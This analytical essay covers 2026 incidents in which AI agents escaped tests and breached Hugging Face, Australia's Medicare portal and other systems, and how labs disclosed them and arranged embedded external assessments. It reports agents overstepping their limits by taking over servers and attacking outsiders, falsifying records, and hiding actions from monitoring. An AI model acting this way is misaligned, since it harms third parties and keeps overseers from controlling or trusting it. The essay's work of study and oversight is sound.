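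It is hard to say what OpenAI as a whole knew in June, because different people each knew a part. A chronology written afterward also makes the danger look more obvious than it was. For example, agents used other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI seems to have pieced this together later.

The handling of the 5 July finding is harder to excuse. Six days before the attack, responders had evidence that the tests had led to a takeover of an internal server. They fixed the flaw and tightened the server's settings, but let the tests resume, assuming the environment was now contained. This resembles a Berk-Nash equilibrium, in which people fit contrary evidence into the few explanations they are considering. In this case, the explanation was faulty software.

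### Identifying the attacker

Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. The alert of 19 July led OpenAI's staff to their own tests, but they still saw no connection with Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the same sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference in August. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the likely connection on 20 July and told the public the next day.

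This record fits ignorance much better than concealment, at least for the days after the attack. If OpenAI had known it was the attacker and wanted to hide it, it would hardly have drawn Hugging Face's attention to the stolen credentials. However, OpenAI's quick announcement is weak evidence that it was being candid, because Hugging Face already had the server name and would probably have identified OpenAI anyway.

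Disclosing an incident is stronger evidence of candor when the company could probably have kept it secret. Suppose an outsider thinks a company is equally likely to be candid or secretive, and that a candid company always discloses. If a secretive company would also disclose 90 percent of the time, because the victim is about to find out, then by Bayes' rule disclosure raises the probability that the company is candid only from 50 to 53 percent. If exposure is unlikely and a secretive company would disclose only 10 percent of the time, disclosure raises that probability to 91 percent.

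### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited outsiders to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI research organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their terms:

- **Scope:** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, all about the models, their instructions, their behaviour and the test.
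- **Access:** The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning, and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack.
- **Publication:** OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms. The investigators could state whether it had removed anything important to their conclusions, and they reported nothing important beyond the redactions they marked.
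- **Money:** METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits for the analysis.

The investigators' visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data and noted that it was incomplete. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit they received 1,196, chosen by a simpler and broader search.

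The investigators then checked whether anything important was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board, looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. In Milgrom's theory, unraveling depends on a listener who can detect withholding, and the investigators could do so, at least for this set of records.

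The investigators added substantially to the company's account. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were probably trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had described them in late July as looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as experiments.

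But the investigators could not establish who at OpenAI knew what. The May warnings came before the agreed period, and the company's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. METR's staff did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims, so the table of warnings above relies on OpenAI's own account.

The investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. The agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. The investigators also disclosed that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders affected some judgement calls during editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions.

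METR has called for more access in such cases. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a thorough investigation requires running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar incidents. That search could have shown how often agents had behaved this way before anyone noticed.

### When the evaluator knew first

Sometimes an evaluator discovers a problem before the developer does. AISI began a hacking test on 25 July with models from OpenAI and another company. On 28 July, AISI detected unusual data transfers through its monitoring and contained the activity within about an hour. It told OpenAI on 3 August, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident the next day.

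AISI counted 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but had not told them exactly how they could use it. In one of the two events, GPT-5.6 Sol tried unsuccessfully to use a public service, with no known effect on anyone outside the test. People could reasonably disagree about whether that is a reportable incident or an untidy test, so the number of incidents a company reports depends partly on how it defines an incident.

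Irregular, a private firm that tests models for OpenAI, notified OpenAI of a different incident on 29 July. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because it had set up the test environment wrongly. A model then attacked a real website whose address happened to match the name of the fictional target. Irregular had believed what it told the models, so nobody was hiding anything when the breach occurred. OpenAI disclosed this case on 4 August too, six days after hearing of it.

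### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the government's response from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament in November.

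OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of past tests. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. The team described a "security vulnerability" that an OpenAI model had found and used to read internal files, and said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records.

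The agency noticed the email on 11 September, confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. It rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September, nine days after the email arrived.

At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and admitted that the company should have told those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him as saying that "we wanted to understand more of the facts" first. He also agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

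OpenAI's delay had two causes, which should be judged differently. The company apparently did not know about the breach at first, although the evidence was in its own records. It found out some time before 12 August, then did not tell the Australian government for at least 29 days. During that time, it published its long report on the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI deliberately waited those 29 days, but the evidence that it planned to keep the breach secret is weak. The victim was so unlikely to discover the breach that a company wanting to hide it could have said nothing, so the late email is better evidence of candour than the prompt announcement in July. This inference is not very strong, because US states were already investigating OpenAI's tests and the company may have expected its records to come out.

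Australian officials sometimes acted much as OpenAI had. When a minister's adviser asked whether the agency had told the AI Safety Institute, its security chief replied that the initial effort had gone into verifying and fixing the problem. He also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public learned of the breaches in late September, when the prime minister announced them.

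### Disclosures by other companies

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The company seems to have volunteered this before the press reported it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta has also said it found unauthorised access by its systems, but leaves open whether journalists had asked about it first.

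The announcements by Anthropic and Meta may be weaker evidence of candour than they seem. OpenAI said on 4 August that Irregular had told it about related incidents involving other companies' models. ITPro, a technology news site, named Irregular in a headline as the source of the misconfigurations behind incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If so, an outside firm already knew about the problem, and none of the three companies could be sure of keeping it quiet.

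Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it was not aware of any incidents involving Australian government websites. How reassuring this is depends on how thoroughly the company searched, because a company that checked only a small part of its records could miss incidents and truthfully say the same. By comparison, OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of records for past incidents.

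### Comparing the delays

| Case | From the event to its discovery by those running the test | From discovery to notice | From notice to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 9 days | Same day, to the victim | 1 day |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days, to the victim | At least 13 days |
| AISI's test | Up to 3 days | 6 days, to the developer | 1 day |
| Irregular's test | Not public | Not public | 6 days after notice to the developer |

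The Hugging Face figure in the table runs from the start of the attack to OpenAI's discovery of its own role. Counting from the first warning in May would give 55 days, nearly the same as for the Medicare portal. In both cases OpenAI had the evidence long before anyone put it together, so better monitoring would have saved more time than a stricter duty to report.

None of the four delays looks like a simple dispute about a legal duty. In the Medicare case, the disagreement was about how certain a company should be before it warns anyone. Australia had no mandatory reporting scheme for such incidents, and Kwon did not argue that OpenAI was entitled to wait. Waiting for certainty avoids false alarms, but it may leave the victim's system open to other attackers. The Medicare portal remained online for almost five weeks after OpenAI recorded the flaw.

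### California's suit: allegation and finding

State officials were less willing to accept ignorance as an explanation. In August, a coalition of state attorneys general demanded more openness from OpenAI and blamed what the Iowa Attorney General called the company's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure safety, a phrase that covers both error and bad faith. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) announced a subpoena on 24 August.

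California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about it, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The state makes these claims on "information and belief", meaning that it thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them, and no court has ruled on them.

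| What the state alleges | What OpenAI has acknowledged or replied | What a court would still need to establish |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped | Some early signals could have led to a quicker response | Whether anyone understood the signs and chose to carry on |
| It knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards | It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability | Whether it knew that the remaining controls were too weak |
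| It falsely assured the public of strict control and constant oversight | It did not monitor agents in ways its own researchers considered important | What the people who gave the assurances believed |
| It obstructed the state's investigation | It has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office | What the state asked for and what OpenAI withheld |

On one point, the complaint is more favorable to OpenAI than the company's own report. The state writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But OpenAI reports that responders had found the takeover of the internal server on 5 July, and that its own monitoring raised the 19 July alert. OpenAI learned from Hugging Face only that the same agents had probably attacked another company.

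In its suit, the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which NPR notes is more than the company had disclosed publicly. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI has also notified more than 100 organisations, but the difference between the two figures doesn't show how many cases are still secret, because a single incident can affect several organisations and others may affect none outside the company.

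The dispute over the investigation most closely fits the theory of disclosure. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports. Both statements can be true, since those reports contain a lot about the agents and much less about what executives knew.

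Pusateri also said that the suit singles out OpenAI over a problem "that's been identified by every major AI lab". That may be relevant to fairness, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people. His point could also help the state argue that the attack was foreseeable, if the other companies had identified the problem before July.

The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than OpenAI spends on its review in a day. A court could count violations differently, and the orders and repayments could cost far more than the penalties.

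### What changed afterwards

OpenAI changed its stated view of when to disclose incidents. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that it is better to inform people "even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company now promises immediate notice and regular updates. OpenAI is also reviewing tests back to November 2025 and has agreed to let outside assessors work with its internal systems. Its earlier repairs focused on one server, but the plan it published in August also covers how it trains and monitors its models.

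By 18 September, OpenAI also had a timetable for public disclosure, which allowed six business days for incidents that were ready to disclose and 12 for those that needed a minor investigation. If OpenAI had applied the longer period to the Medicare breach, starting on 12 August, the public would have known about it by 28 August.

The suit could discourage this new openness. California built its case partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, so other companies may conclude that publishing an incident report exposes them to lawsuits. In Verrecchia's model, that risk would add to the cost of disclosure and make silence more attractive unless the penalty for silence also rose. A mandatory reporting scheme could raise that penalty. Australia is considering one, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome it.

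Reporting deadlines usually start when a company discovers an incident, so they cannot shorten the time before discovery. Under a 15-day deadline like the one in California's SB 53, Australia would have received notice of the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks sooner than it did. The breach would still have gone unnoticed for up to 54 days, and only a duty to monitor tests or search old records could have shortened that period.

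## Outside assessors inside the companies: terms and disputes

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models by querying them remotely. In an embedded assessment, they work inside the developer, usually in its offices, where they can use internal systems, read internal records and talk to staff. Charnock, Williams and colleagues point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) that inspectors already work on site in banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to embedded assessments in autumn 2026, but on very different terms, which determine how much a favourable report should reassure a regulator.

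### From pledges to agreements

METR piloted the method in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to a pilot at OpenAI, which ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with the six-day investigation of the Hugging Face attack. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. The evaluators had no right to disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

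Both pilots found weaknesses that the developer apparently did not know about, so the best evidence so far for embedded assessments is that they correct honest errors. Neither pilot tested whether assessors would catch a company that was hiding something.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to slow down. The first step in his plan was to let outside evaluators work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access.

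On 29 September, six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. OpenAI summarized its commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company could keep that promise with a much narrower assessment than the one Altman had pledged.

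In the contract negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what the outside evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV. One of Reuters' sources said Anthropic had recently become more open. The information a company most wants to protect can also be relevant to how dangerous its model is, so the two sides can disagree about a redaction in good faith.

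METR published its own proposals on 14 October, asking for private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

### What each company agreed to

The table summarises the public terms. "Unclear" means that they do not settle the point.

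| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Duration** | Ongoing, by Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Systems and records** | About the same as Anthropic's own risk teams; no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | Versions and records from one large training run | Model internals and training runs |
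| **Staff and internal messages** | Staff may share information as with a colleague; message channels unclear | Approved staff; no Slack | Approved staff; no Slack | Staff unclear; no Slack | Staff unclear; no Slack |
| **Who may publish** | METR, with no veto by Anthropic | Apollo, in two reports | Transluce, but only about released models | Unclear | Goodfire, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
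| **Grounds for redaction** | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Unclear | Unclear |

Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company computers, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto publication, according to a company post quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, though it will try to share such details when the stakes justify it.

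METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval but get less access than METR. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the company's August risk report and needs approval to publish. Someone who has heard that Anthropic gives outsiders employee-level access could easily give too much weight to SecureBio's review.

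OpenAI gave each assessor a different task. Apollo Research will look for "subversion", meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that keep it or its successors under control. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that it has not occurred during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal.

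*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, gives the fullest public account of any of these agreements. Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it is not allowed to publish results about such models, which outsiders have no other way to test. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

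METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR and OpenAI have also tentatively agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

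Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. Such work could make models safer without a regulator learning much about them.

OpenAI's publication terms have improved during the year. In June, METR needed the company's approval to publish its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. In the summer pilot, the evaluators could publish a summary but could not disclose redactions. Apollo and Transluce can now say when redactions affected their conclusions.

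It is too early to judge the results of the November agreements. Transluce's six weeks will end in mid-January 2027 at the earliest. Apollo did not announce a start date, but if its four months began with the announcement, they would end in mid-March.

### Facts that assessors learn in conversation

OpenAI also lets Apollo publish information from its employees only if OpenAI confirms it in a formal attestation or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying that if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions.

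Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in October.

1. Apollo can look for the gap in the monitoring records. If it finds the gap, it can publish the finding without an attestation, subject to redactions.
2. If the records are missing or out of scope, Apollo can ask OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said.
3. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report that it did, but cannot publish what the engineer said.

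There is a reasonable case for this rule. Engineers can be wrong or repeat rumours, and an assessor that published their remarks unchecked could harm the company unfairly. The rule also lets Apollo use a conversation as a lead.

But the rule could work badly when a company is honestly mistaken. Suppose an assessor had heard about the agents' message board from the one OpenAI team that knew of it in May 2026, and had asked for an attestation. The leaders of incident response, who apparently did not know about the board, might have declined to confirm it. Outsiders could then have mistaken ignorance for concealment. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating with each refusal whether it believes the statement is false, cannot confirm it, or considers the information confidential.

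Apollo may also hear less than it needs to. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo can speak to, although Apollo can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would probably deter an employee who wants to report something embarrassing. The private interviews in METR's October proposal would make it easier to speak up.

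### Does OpenAI's programme meet Altman's promise?

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors have very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She also objected that none of them can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use for work messages. Those messages could show what employees thought at the time, which would help distinguish deception from error.

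Mother Jones criticises OpenAI for influencing who its assessors are, whom they can interview and how much they see, and for giving each assessor different terms. The magazine discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements and considers all four organisations good choices, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

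OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that the assessors get deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

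This reply defends the programme as a start but does not show that the access is employee-like. Charnock and colleagues define embedded access as comparable to that of employees who do similar risk assessments, or of senior alignment researchers. Transluce says its own access is not "employee-level" or "employee-like", so the critics are right about the terms announced in November.

The lack of standards is only a partial excuse. METR had published detailed proposals a month before, the AI Evaluator Forum had outlined minimum conditions, and Anthropic had already signed a broader agreement. OpenAI may still have needed time to protect its systems, particularly after its agents' behaviour in the summer.

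It remains unclear whether OpenAI has abandoned the pledge or is working towards it. The company has agreed in principle to a follow-up with Transluce in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. But Mowshowitz notes that the November announcement cites the White House accord and does not mention Altman's pledge, which he reads as an apparent retreat. The contracts alone are weak evidence of bad faith, because a chief executive who made a sincere promise and then met resistance from lawyers could end up with the same contracts as one who never meant to keep it.

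### What researchers had proposed

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended the first of their four assurance levels as a baseline for all frontier AI. They described that level as the peak of existing practice and wanted the leading companies to reach the second level soon. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole.

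METR's arrangement with Anthropic probably comes closer to the second level than any of OpenAI's arrangements do. The attestation rule, for example, makes Apollo rely on company statements when it lacks other evidence. Neither company's terms come near the fourth level, where an auditor could rule out material deception.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own criteria instead of just checking a company's chosen approach. OpenAI has long presented outside testing as a check on its claims, and *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes evaluations that "confirm or provide additional evidence to" claims about safety. Apollo's assessment follows this pattern, so it could confirm all four claims and still miss a danger that none of them covers.

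The September paper by Charnock and colleagues sets out four options for public disclosure. Disclosure theory suggests what a reader could infer from each.

| What the public gets | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|
| No information about the review | Nothing, since the reader does not know that there is evidence to disclose |
| A statement that the review occurred | The developer has results, so continued silence about them is some evidence of bad news |
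| A summary report | The main conclusions, but usually not how strong the evidence is |
| A detailed report | The findings, the evidence and the gaps, apart from redactions |

Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and the evaluator would say whether a redaction affects the conclusions. They also want the developer to publish a plan for acting on the recommendations and to report its progress.

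They prefer continuous assessments because models and safeguards change quickly. With a fixed period, a company also knows when its assessors will leave and can postpone whatever it does not want them to see, just as a developer can when it knows how many audits the regulator has left. Unannounced visits, another option in the paper, would make postponement less useful.

Assessors who find something serious need someone to report it to. The paper's options range from having no formal procedure to reporting to a senior employee, an independent oversight body or a government body. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly, which lets it bypass management but doesn't give it a route to a regulator. As assessments mature, Charnock and colleagues would also have assessors report serious concerns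 to government if other mechanisms fail to address them.

### Which terms make concealment harder

In the earlier inspection game, an audit deters concealment if the audit rate multiplied by the chance of detection is at least one-half. Permanent assessors bring the audit rate to 100 percent, so the chance of detection has to be at least 50 percent. Suppose they can see 60 percent of the places where a company might hide a problem, and find it 80 percent of the time when it is in view. The chance of detection is then

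0.6 × 0.8 = 48 percent,

which is not quite enough. If they can see 90 percent of those places, it rises to 72 percent.

This calculation assumes that the problem is equally likely to be anywhere. A developer that knows where the problem is can exclude it from the scope, which reduces the chance of detection to zero. Who sets the scope therefore matters at least as much as how wide it is. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and it agreed with Apollo on which claims, models and periods to assess. METR's assignment at OpenAI leaves the company less room to steer the assessment away from a problem, because OpenAI chose the training run by a simple criterion, its size, and METR decides what to look for within it.

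OpenAI's control over interviews has a similar effect. Suppose a company has 40 people working on safety, four of whom know about a problem, and assessors can interview ten. If the assessors choose the ten at random, they have a 70 percent chance of meeting at least one of the four. If the company chooses, it can make sure they meet none. It could also exclude all four by accident, for example by approving only senior staff when only junior engineers know about the problem.

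OpenAI's agreements limit its ability to influence the assessors. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that the company may withhold information from Apollo because of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which reason was behind a refusal, since a damaging record can also contain trade secrets. Transluce's right to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused may be more useful, because readers can then look for patterns, such as refusals that all concern one model, which would be more suspicious than scattered ones.

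### Redactions and refusals as evidence

After the summer pilot at OpenAI, readers could not tell whether the assessors had found no problems or a finding had been deleted, much as in Dye's model. Apollo and Transluce can at least reveal that something is missing.

How worried readers should then be depends on how often the company withholds harmless information. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a fact Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm concerns a serious fault, and that OpenAI refuses to attest to 80 percent of such facts. If OpenAI refuses only 20 percent of harmless requests, a refusal raises the regulator's estimate to

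(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) ≈ 63 percent.

If the company refuses 60 percent of harmless requests, the estimate rises only to 36 percent. A company could therefore hide a fault by refusing many harmless requests too, so that refusals looked routine. Broad grounds for redaction, such as the "other non-public information" in Transluce's agreement, allow the same tactic.

Anthropic's narrow categories leave less room for this, provided that they are in fact narrow. METR's right to comment on redactions also helps, because METR has read the redacted text. If METR writes that a redaction was unjustified, a regulator does not have to rely on guesses about the company's habits, although METR could itself be too lenient or too suspicious.

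All of this puts pressure on a company only if readers react to missing evidence. The volunteers in laboratory disclosure games were often not suspicious enough when information was withheld, and a busy official might likewise skip a sentence about a refused attestation. Assessors could make refusals harder to overlook by listing them at the front of each report, next to the conclusions they affect.

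### Money, choice and a small field

Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic requires its evaluators to have no stake in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. These rules remove the most direct conflict of interest, which corrupted audits in the Gujarat trial.

However, the companies still choose their assessors, and access to an unreleased model is valuable even without a fee. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027, but the two have not finalised terms, so a harsh first report could put that return at risk. There is no evidence that this will influence Transluce. But the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who also took no payment, admitted that worries about future access for outsiders had influenced some of their decisions.

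OpenAI must also approve the members of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening is necessary, since a spy or a future employee of a competitor could do damage. A regulator might still ask how many people OpenAI rejected and why.

OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But an assessor that might later sell itself to the company it assesses would have a reason to please that company, so acquisition talks belong in the financial disclosures that Brundage and colleagues want to make mandatory.

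The paper also recommends standard contract terms to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and urgent work on ways to pay auditors that leave them less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit body modelled on the one that oversees US accounting firms would supervise the auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo or Transluce. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could benefit from wider demand for audits.

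The field is still very small. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its team at Anthropic has six members, as does Apollo's team at OpenAI. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. His firm sells security services, but the arithmetic supports his point. If six assessors each carefully read 50 documents every working day for four months, they would read about 25,500, roughly a third of the messages and files that the agents exchanged in the Hugging Face incident alone.

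Assessors can use AI to search such volumes, but they face the same drawbacks as the investigators of that incident. They can also read a random sample, which works well for common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If one document in 10,000 reveals a fault, a random sample of 25,500 has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one, compared with 22 percent for a sample of 2,500, and the assessor who reads that document must still recognise its significance.

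METR's presence in both companies could help regulators, because it could compare their safeguards directly. Anthropic's confidentiality rules limit that benefit by keeping the embedded team's work even from METR colleagues who collaborate with the company on other projects. Cooling-off periods also protect secrets, but they could make it harder to recruit people who want to work at a developer later.

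Charnock and colleagues suggest combining several organisations when one lacks the necessary expertise. A regulator that wanted a second opinion on OpenAI would currently have to choose an organisation other than the four that already have agreements with the company, or use one of those four and publish the connection.
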